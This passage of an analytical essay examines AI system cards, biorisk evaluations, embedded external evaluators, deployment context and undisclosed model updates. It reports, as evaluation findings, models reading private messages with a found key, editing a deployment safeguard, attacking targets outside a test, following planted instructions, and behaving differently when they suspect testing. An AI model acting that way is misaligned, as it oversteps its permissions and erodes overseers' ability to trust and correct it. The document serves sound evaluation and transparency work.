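In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined biological risk testing at eight companies. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of these (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on whether they tested for biological risk. Among the rest, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

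They found that such question sets are much better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, provided the testers made a decent attempt to elicit its abilities. A high score is ambiguous because the questions differ so much from the work of making a weapon. In one part of LAB-Bench, the model has to find errors that the test's designers inserted into published laboratory protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it isn't clear what the score measures. The Virology Capabilities Test is more informative because its questions draw on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. But no written test measures skill with laboratory equipment, or whether an attacker could get access to a well-equipped laboratory.

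Tests with human participants measure more directly whether a model helps people cause harm, but the reports on them were hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trial for Opus 4, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without the model's help. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125%. Ho and Berg allow that the scale may have gone above 100%, but the card didn't give its range, which would have been of little use to someone seeking a weapon.

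They concluded that the existing tests weren't strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections, because the tests couldn't rule out that possibility. This fits Stein-Perlman's argument better than it may seem to. If the tests can't settle the question, the release depends on the company's policy for handling uncertainty, and OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have treated similar uncertainty differently. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below its threshold, while Anthropic acted as though Opus 4 might be above its own. That policy matters more to the judgment than any of the scores, and a template made up of test results has no field for it.

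Better tests would help somewhat. Ho and Berg suggest laboratory trials with real participants, perhaps every six months, since running one for each release would cost too much. These trials could still overstate the danger if the task is too easy or the laboratory is already equipped, or understate it if the trial is much shorter than a real attempt.

### How often documents support their claims

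Unsupported conclusions are common outside biology too. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rates 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims come from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same benchmarks.

| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
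| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims, which is about what one would get by treating all 412 claims as independent. Many claims came from the same documents, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The sample also didn't include the leading companies' long system cards, which contain far more evidence per claim than a typical Hugging Face card. Even so, the lower figure for safety claims is what we would expect if authors have a template for reporting benchmark scores and nothing comparable for arguing that a model is safe.

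### Where companies now give their reasoning

Stein-Perlman's criticism is less accurate today. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow the argument from threshold to release. The clearest were Anthropic's card for Claude 4 and Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, where a reader who disagrees can point to the step they think is wrong. Anthropic described one range of results that would rule a danger out, another that would rule it in, and a middle range where it would take precautions. Meta reported that Muse Spark probably reached the high-risk level in chemistry and biology without safeguards, but argued that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release in its own app.

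OpenAI has also improved by basing its threshold for the virology test on experts' scores, but readers still need an argument for why reaching that threshold indicates danger.

Anthropic publishes much of its reasoning in separate risk reports. Its February 2026 Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the unredacted report. It also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

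METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found weaknesses in the argument. It thought the alignment tests might have missed problems because the model could tell that it was being tested, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests hadn't caught. It was more confident in the conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Part of the support for the conclusion therefore didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, and readers couldn't learn this from a card that gave only the conclusion.

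Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows how the public version of a judgment can leave out its uncertainty. Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level it was using as an early warning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

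In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was a defensible summary of its central estimate, but a reader would plan differently for "just under 2 and possibly over" than for "not yet 2". A field for the estimate and its range would have taken one line, and a blank would have been easy to notice.

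### What Audit Cards would record about the evaluator

When a judgment matters this much, readers also need to know who made it and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for recording this, drawing on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. The writer of an Audit Card justifies the main choices, states the assumptions and limitations, and fills in six kinds of information. The card can be a separate document or part of a system card.

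Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside evaluators, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (fully reported).

| Information | What the author states | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The goal and scope, and what would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
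| Access | What the evaluators could see and use, with how much time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose the evaluators and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how to request corrections | 1.10 |

The 20 reports scored best on the fields closest to an ordinary test report. Only seven included any information about access, three included any about selection or payment, and none covered either topic fully. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

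Unwillingness seems unlikely to explain all of this. Saying that a test took five days or that nobody paid the testers reveals nothing commercially sensitive, and a report could get full marks for review by explaining that there had been none. Staufer and colleagues also let authors give backgrounds anonymously and in aggregate. But a company that pays its evaluators may prefer not to draw attention to it. Practice also varied within Google, whose four documents averaged between 0.56 and 1.44, so it probably depended a good deal on who wrote the report.

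### Levels of outside access

"External testing" can mean anything from a few days with a chatbot to months with a model's internals. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out. They propose three levels that a report could simply name:

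- **AL1:** evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, with minimal information about it. This might do for a minor update.
- **AL2:** they also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and get substantial information. This might suit a large jump in ability.
- **AL3:** they have full access to the internals, can train the model further and get comprehensive information. This might suit a release that depends on the evaluators' findings.

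Giving outside evaluators more access mainly reduces false negatives, where a dangerous ability exists and nobody finds it. It can also correct false alarms, because evaluators with more time can rerun a surprising test. But it increases the risk of leaks, and company staff have to spend time supervising them. Charnock and colleagues think other industries have found ways to manage both problems, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison.

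Real arrangements often don't fit a single access level, though one would be easy to add to a card. An evaluator may read a company's internal documents for weeks without seeing inside the model. Cards would be more useful if they reported model access, information and time separately, as Charnock and colleagues do in their underlying classification. None of the three covers whether evaluators can interview staff or publish their findings, which became the main points of dispute in late 2026.

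### METR at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by questioning a model.

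Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders would see that information and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

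METR had by then been studying Anthropic's research speed for two months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details that most of the reports in the Audit Cards study left out. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

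METR recorded its inference about Anthropic's rate of progress fairly well. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, but this fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, and METR offered two explanations for the difference. As Brinsa notes, the report also says that most of the staff who worked on the assessment shared the main judgment, which indicates that some did not.

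METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of redactions, which states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. A table like this lets readers distinguish what a company withheld from what nobody knew, which is usually impossible with a system card. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies and states that, apart from a few noted exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

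Readers of the October assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that they shouldn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might well have to withdraw from an audit. But METR did publicly disagree with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence of its independence. The criticism is strongest on authority, since METR can't make Anthropic act on the disagreements it publishes.

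### Four assessors at OpenAI

A month later, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
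| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

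OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Transluce describes similar terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and promises to list which requests for access OpenAI approved and declined. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, including those results.

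Disagreement within OpenAI can also go unrecorded, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the safety team objected to a release. No experiment on the model could confirm that, so it stays out of the report unless OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers still don't learn what the objection was.

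Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

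Goodfire's role is the hardest to describe as independent assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. The Integrity field of an Audit Card is meant to record facts like these.

### Can a company state its thresholds in advance?

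A developer could object that all this requires precision that doesn't exist. Tests saturate within months, so a threshold may be meaningless by the time a model reaches it. A precise threshold can also be useless, as Anthropic's apparent threshold of 125% shows. Much of the relevant evidence, such as weeks of public use without an incident, isn't a test score. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

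I think this is a good argument against basing a release decision on one number, but a much weaker one against writing down the reasons for the decision.

Judges publish their reasons and dissents even in cases that no formula could settle. Cotra argues that the evidence should be public because the science is immature, and nobody can develop standards from judgments they can't inspect.

A claim can also be refutable without a numerical threshold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. One of the four claims Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case would refute that claim, and readers know this before the evaluation starts.

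However, employees who expect their objections to appear in a system card may phrase them more cautiously or keep them to themselves. A company could reduce this risk by reporting objections without names, along with its answer to each, which would take a paragraph for most releases.

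## What the documents say about the setting in which a model is used

The same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another, so a safety judgment also depends on the *deployment context*, the surroundings in which people use the model. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on a general-purpose model. The context includes:

- the product and its purpose, here a help desk on the pharmacy's website
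- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the pharmacy gives the model before a customer types anything
- the tools, such as a way to look up prescriptions
- the safeguards, such as a filter for questions about lethal doses
- the users, some of them ill, very young or confused
- the scale, perhaps 50,000 conversations a day
- other AI agents, such as an insurer's agent that contacts the chatbot about a claim

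The context is what the pharmacy built and who can reach it, and the pharmacy knows most of that before the first customer arrives. Context differs from intended use, which is what the pharmacy wants the chatbot to be used for and may be limited to questions about opening hours and refills. It also differs from usage data, which record what customers did. The logs may later show that a fifth of customers asked whether they could combine two drugs.

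The 2018 model card's field for intended use can't fill this gap, because an honest entry for a general-purpose model, such as "writing, coding, research and conversation", rules out almost nothing. Companies can list banned uses, but they usually do so in a separate usage policy. The omission is structural, because even a candid author could complete the field without telling readers whether the model can spend their money or read their email.

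### Tested and used set-ups of GPT-6 Astra

In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes many of its test set-ups in enough detail for readers to compare them with what users get.

| Evaluation | Set-up in the test | Is this what users get? |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests taken from real conversations | Model without system-level safeguards | No |
| Requests from users under 18 | Protections for teenagers switched on | Largely, if OpenAI recognises the user as a teenager |
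| Jailbreaks | Model without its production safeguards | No |
| Hidden instructions in outside content, tested by the security firm Gray Swan | Version with safeguards on | Largely |
| Respecting blocked actions and warnings | Model without system-level safeguards | No |
| False claims about finished coding work | No standard developer prompt, which OpenAI includes in all its own products | Not in OpenAI's products, but possibly in those its customers build |
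| Purchases, messages and file changes in workplace software | With and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval | Yes, for the version with the policy |
| Coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | Real coding software and system prompt, simulated tool responses | Close for staff, less so for customers |

OpenAI has a good reason to remove the safeguards. It wants to see how the model itself behaves, and a model that behaves well without a filter is less of a worry if the filter fails. Scores for the bare model will usually overstate the danger in the finished product, but readers can't tell by how much, and they have to work out which safeguards were missing from which test. The developer could add a column like the last one above in very little time.

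The workplace tests are the most useful because OpenAI published results both with and without the approval policy. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of the tests and Astra, the newer model, in 3.4%. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore about 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it, and both ratios fairly describe how much the newer model improved. GPT-5.6 Luna, another older model, did slightly worse than Sol without the policy and slightly better with it, although the gaps are small enough that chance could explain them.

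In testing, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. OpenAI made the tests difficult on purpose, so neither number predicts the rate in an ordinary office, but a customer who wrote a new system prompt and left the policy out would lose most of the protection.

A single instruction can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings OpenAI includes in the card, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions for the same kind of exercise ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Astra often suspected that the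 exercise was a simulation, so the institute wasn't sure how either rate would apply to a real network.

Testing and use also differ in how often a model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI replayed past coding tasks from its staff with Astra in place of the original models. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original conversations came from a mix of models, which accounts for some of the gap. Still, even when a developer copies the product's software and prompt exactly, the model may doubt that the work is real.

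Users can also choose settings outside the tested set-up. In August 2026 OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a slider for how much effort the model puts into an answer. OpenAI tested that update to *GPT-5.6* for everyday safety only at the lowest setting. For higher settings, the update's card has dangerous-capability results but no results on everyday safety topics such as mental health. More reasoning may well make the answers safer, but the card doesn't show whether it does.

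### The parts around the model

*Blueprints of Trust*, by five authors at the software company Red Hat, compares a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. The authors find that most system cards concentrate on the model and omit the parts around it, including the servers that run it, the stores of saved answers, the connections to outside data, the filters and the logs. The cards also tend to lack security details about these parts, such as who can log in, how long the system keeps records and whether anyone has installed the latest fixes.

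If an assistant answers questions from a company's own files, its main risk may be showing an employee a document that only the directors should see. Whether this happens depends mostly on the file permissions and on how long the system stores earlier answers. A better model wouldn't help much, and testing the model alone wouldn't find the problem.

The finding is a judgement by people who work with these systems, and they don't support it with a count of cards. Red Hat sells software for running AI models, so its staff have a commercial reason to think a model's surroundings matter. But the main headings of the OpenAI and Anthropic cards compared earlier fit the description. Microsoft is a partial exception because it publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products. These notes cover the data a product uses, its failure modes and its controls, and the authors regard them as equivalent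 to system cards.

They propose a Hazard-Aware System Card with three essential parts:

- **System blueprint:** an overview of the AI and non-AI components and how data moves between them, the exact models inside, and the intended scope.
- **Hazard analysis:** a log of possible harms found before launch, the probability of each, and the safeguard meant to prevent it.
- **Incidents and fixes:** the security flaws and safety hazards that the current version repairs, each with an identifier.

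Their worked example is an imaginary health chatbot. Users discover that it gives dangerous medical advice if they frame a question around a celebrity's wellness routine. The engineers make the filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and add a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to refer such questions to a professional. Neither fix changes the main model, so a card about that model would have been accurate both before and after the incident without ever mentioning the problem.

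The proposal would close much of the gap, but it lets a vendor leave out the hosting platform, the way its agents are organised, and components such as the database that the assistant searches. The authors criticise other people's cards for omitting these parts, yet they made them optional so that companies wouldn't have to reveal sensitive designs. A company could therefore complete every essential field with a high-level diagram and still not disclose what a security team would most want to check. Neither the essential nor the optional list includes the number of people who use the system.

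### Models that anyone can download

A developer who publishes a model's weights usually can't observe how people use it, unlike a company that runs the model on its own servers. Someone may remove the safety training and connect the model to a bank account without telling anyone. The download also doesn't include the developer's filters and monitoring, so tests of the developer's own chatbot may be of little use in judging the downloaded model.

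Chae and colleagues, who examined 500 cards for such models, argue that a card alone can't govern these later uses. They want developers to combine it with an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model, and a licence, which gives the rules legal force. At present these documents often conflict. For example, if a developer publishes a list of banned uses but releases the model under a standard open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, the licence undermines the ban because it permits use for any purpose.

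Joining the three documents would make the developer's wishes clearer and easier to enforce. It would add much less information about the setting in which the model is actually used, because a licence still states how people should use a model. Even a fully candid developer doesn't have that information, so the structure of the original model card isn't the reason it's missing. The person who builds the product has it, but may never have written a model card.

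### Use inside the company

A company's own staff are often a model's first users, and they may give it access to source code and internal accounts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card and its November card for GPT-6.2 both have a section on internal deployment. Both cover models at the Critical level in cybersecurity, which triggers the framework's rules for internal use. The October card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna has no such section between training data and model safety.

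The Astra section is almost entirely about controls. It covers the encryption and alignment tests described earlier, and a period of restricted use before OpenAI made the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent. It also describes a monitoring system that alerts people who can stop a task. The section doesn't give the number of employees who used Astra, when they started or what they used it for. Mowshowitz summarised the equivalent GPT-6.2 section in only two sentences, essentially saying that the internal controls resemble the external ones.

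OpenAI put more revealing information in the alignment chapter, in its report on the replayed coding tasks. In one case, a staff member had asked for help with duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. In another, a safeguard allowed changes to go live only from the main, reviewed version of the code, and Astra edited the safeguard to make an exception. These cases come from a simulation, but they show much more clearly than a list of controls does that the model works near live systems and private messages, for people in a hurry.

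Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or 0.063%, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls the prevalence very low. Whether it is low enough depends on how many tasks the model handles. At that rate, 1,000 tasks a day would produce a serious flag every day or two, and a million would produce about 630 a day. The daily number of tasks would take one line to report, and without it a reader can't tell which estimate is closer.

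A model can do harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in which many agents were at work at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, separates three stages. The company aims to contain models in isolated environments during research, to test alignment and monitor behaviour closely during internal deployment, and to protect against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. These stages would make sensible headings for a card. The Astra section on internal deployment has one sentence on the research stage, about "strict controls for training and evaluations".

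OpenAI has also begun to test how its models behave around other agents. In one test, it gave a model a browsing task, cut it off from the internet and let it find a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. The test used a single board with planted messages, which is different from the situation of a customer whose agents deal with thousands of strangers' agents.

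### A card for a classifier of abuse images

Developers can document context well when a product has one job. OpenAI (2026) published a model card on November 16 for a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, but that method can't recognise new ones. The card has sections on the classifier's intended uses, how to fit it into a wider child safety system, tests with real traffic and with partners, and known limitations.

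OpenAI also controls who uses the classifier, which it offers free to organisations it has approved. An applicant needs a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US body that receives such reports, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes Coop, a free tool for reviewing and reporting harmful content, and worked with OpenAI to connect it to the classifier. OpenAI therefore knew roughly what setting the classifier would be used in when it wrote the card, because it had made some of that setting a condition of access.

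One section explains why precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be very different on a real platform from what it was in a test. The reason is that abusive images are rare. Take an imaginary classifier that flags 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

| | Test set, half of it abusive | Platform where 1 image in 10,000 is abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
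| Abusive images flagged | 4,250 | 85 |
| Harmless images flagged | 5 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 99.9% | about 8% |

Both columns describe the same classifier. A platform that sized its review team from the test result would have far too few reviewers, and each false flag may be an innocent person's photograph.

OpenAI estimated that, on actual user uploads, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Its precision would therefore nearly double, since 1 / 0.52 is about 1.9. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also gives results from three early partners. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or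 animations. These three figures would be easy to misread without context because the first is a precision, the second depends on the company's rules for banning people, and the third is the share of a particular kind of material that the classifier found.

Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the 2018 model card proposal, was one of five experts who assessed OpenAI's model card. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, found the details on precision and missed images useful for deciding where to set a detection threshold and when to bring in a human reviewer. They also valued the breakdown of results by age, race and sex. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It was therefore roughly two and a half to four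 times as likely to miss an image of a Black child.

Rodriguez and colleagues also criticize OpenAI for using US racial categories, which don't measure how people look and may mean little to a platform elsewhere. The gap matters in practice only as far as the test images resemble real ones, and they want OpenAI to investigate its causes and demonstrate improvement. No other maker of such a classifier has published a card, so nobody can tell whether the alternatives are better. ROOST notes that the card reports weaker results for images of the youngest children and acknowledges that OpenAI hadn't tested video.

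These reviewers were inclined to welcome the card. Three of the five had called for similar cards earlier in 2026, in Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, and one of the three, Camille François, works at ROOST. Their praise is less informative than the numbers, which anyone can read and which don't make OpenAI look good.

ROOST had designed Coop to display a model card for every outside detection tool, even if the card's fields were empty. Makers of such tools had still held back from publishing the information, partly because the first to publish would attract the criticism and possibly the lawsuits. An empty field showed that information was missing, but it didn't remove the reason for withholding it. OpenAI then published a card much closer to the 2018 design than its chatbot cards are, including the comparison between groups of people that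 has nearly vanished from its chatbot cards, so the old form still works for a classifier with a narrow use.

### What is known about use and impact

A description of the set-up can't tell anyone what people went on to do with it. Usage data can, but developers publish little of it, and the Transparency Index gives companies low scores for usage and impact. Tanjaya and Pratt, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, collected more than 70 examples of how organisations gather and document such information. They sort it into four practices:

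- sharing usage information, such as activity by country, industry and task, total chat time, and the applications that others have built
- supporting research on wider effects, including those on jobs and the environment
- reporting incidents, violations of the rules, and what the company did about them
- sharing the feedback that users submit

The examples are evidence that companies can collect this information. Tanjaya and Pratt list five obstacles to doing it more widely, and a better template would help with only some of them. A template could fix the lack of agreed norms for what to report, while money and coordination could reduce the shortage of systems for sharing data. Companies also have poor incentives to publish evidence of harm, which a template won't change. For open models, the information is scattered among people who don't report to anybody, so Tanjaya and Pratt recommend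 research into how to collect it.

Usage data can conflict with test results. In August 2026, the updated *GPT-5.6* Sol did significantly worse than the previous ChatGPT model in simulated conversations about self-harm. When OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses. The product's safeguards may have caught the bad answers, the simulated users may have been more extreme than real ones, or the trial may have been too small to detect a rare failure. OpenAI said it would investigate. The card doesn't give the trial's size, so readers can't judge the third explanation. They are still better off having both results than only one.

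Incident counts need careful interpretation because they depend on how hard somebody looked as well as how much harm occurred. ROOST notes that reports of child abuse images may rise as more platforms get detection tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. A developer that monitors well and publishes what it finds could therefore look worse than one that doesn't monitor. A useful report on usage would include how the company searched for incidents and what share of activity the search covered.

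### Is context the deployer's to document?

A developer could answer that the context is the responsibility of whoever deploys the model. The pharmacy wrote the system prompt, connected the prescription records and knows its customers. No developer can write a card for every product someone might build, and a list of those products would soon be out of date. *Blueprints of Trust* gives this view some support. It says that the people who build whole systems are well placed to record the details. It also asks the vendor to estimate how likely a hazard is for a given input, but not how much damage it would do, because that depends on where the system is used.

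This seems right for the pharmacy's chatbot, but it doesn't excuse gaps in the cards for ChatGPT or internal coding agents, because OpenAI both develops and deploys those and knows the whole set-up.

The pharmacy also needs to know which instructions the safety results relied on and how much worse the model behaved without them. Only the developer has this information, and the pharmacy can't sensibly choose a system prompt without it. OpenAI's two sets of workplace results are an example of what it needs, and a developer could publish similar pairs for the other main safeguards without knowing anything about pharmacies. For each important test, the card would give the set-up, the result, and the result with one protection removed.

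Responsibility for recording scale and interactions with other agents is harder to assign. If the pharmacy's chatbot and the insurer's agent start to share patients' details in a way that neither company intended, each company may find only half of an odd conversation in its own logs. A developer whose model runs both could notice the same pattern across hundreds of customers, subject to its privacy commitments, and no deployer could write that entry on the developer's behalf.

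## Changes to a model after its card is published

A card describes a model as it was at release. The developer can then change almost every part of the product without changing its name, so a pharmacy that built its chatbot in March may get different answers in June from a model with the same name. The developer may have trained the model further, which alters its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It may also have rewritten its own system prompt, adjusted a safety filter, added a tool or changed the routing rules that determine which of several models answers a question.

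Developers sometimes announce in the card itself that such changes are coming. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, and that it would keep adjusting them to reduce their effect on legitimate users.

A card can also go out of date when the company changes nothing. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix them, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Each jailbreak that attackers find makes the product less safe than it seemed at launch, even with the same weights and filters. New tools that other companies connect to the model can have the same effect, and so can new users. For example, a homework app for teenagers might adopt a model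 that its developer tested mostly on adults' requests.

A log of changes would record a new filter, but only repeated testing can reveal a new attack. On August 3, 2026, OpenAI added a passage to its July card describing a test with GPT-Red, an AI model it had trained to discover new ways of attacking other models. In the test, GPT-Red attacked the same GPT-5.6 models the card already covered.

On release day, a candid author knows exactly which version the team tested and could state which later changes would make the results obsolete. In the 2018 template's version field, an author could honestly write "GPT-5", which is too coarse because one name can cover many versions. The absence of the later changes themselves isn't a structural omission, since nobody can record them before they happen.

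### What counts as a silent update

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to an AI system in use that materially affects the behaviour users see, without public disclosure. An announcement counts as disclosure only if it ties the change to a named version and a date. Retraining a model isn't a silent update if the developer publishes the new version number, but adjusting a filter without disclosing it is, even though the weights stay the same.

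The definition depends on a distinction between three kinds of names. "GPT-5" is a family name for a product line. "gpt-5-2025-08-07" is a snapshot identifier, which refers to one fixed version. An alias is a name that software can call and that the company can later point at a different snapshot. Setting a model's randomness to zero makes answers more consistent within one snapshot but doesn't keep that snapshot in service.

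Abraham and Bucknall sort the possible changes into three layers.

| Layer | What can change |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights, through further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) |
| System | System prompts, filters, sources the model searches, tools, routing, the computation allowed per answer, and the tokenizer that splits text into word fragments |
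| Surface | Differences between a company's chatbot and its API (the interface that other companies' software calls), and a switch of model in the middle of a conversation |

Retesting the weights would detect only changes in the model layer. Most items in the table are in the system layer, which a company can usually change much faster than it can retrain a model.

Customers can also get a different system by changing supplier. Together AI and Groq, two companies that run other developers' models, both offer OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Together AI discloses that it stores the weights in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose its format. By default, Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's service listed the model until September 10. The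 original developer's card can't describe all these versions, and the hosts rarely write cards of their own.

### Ten releases behind the name "deepseek-chat"

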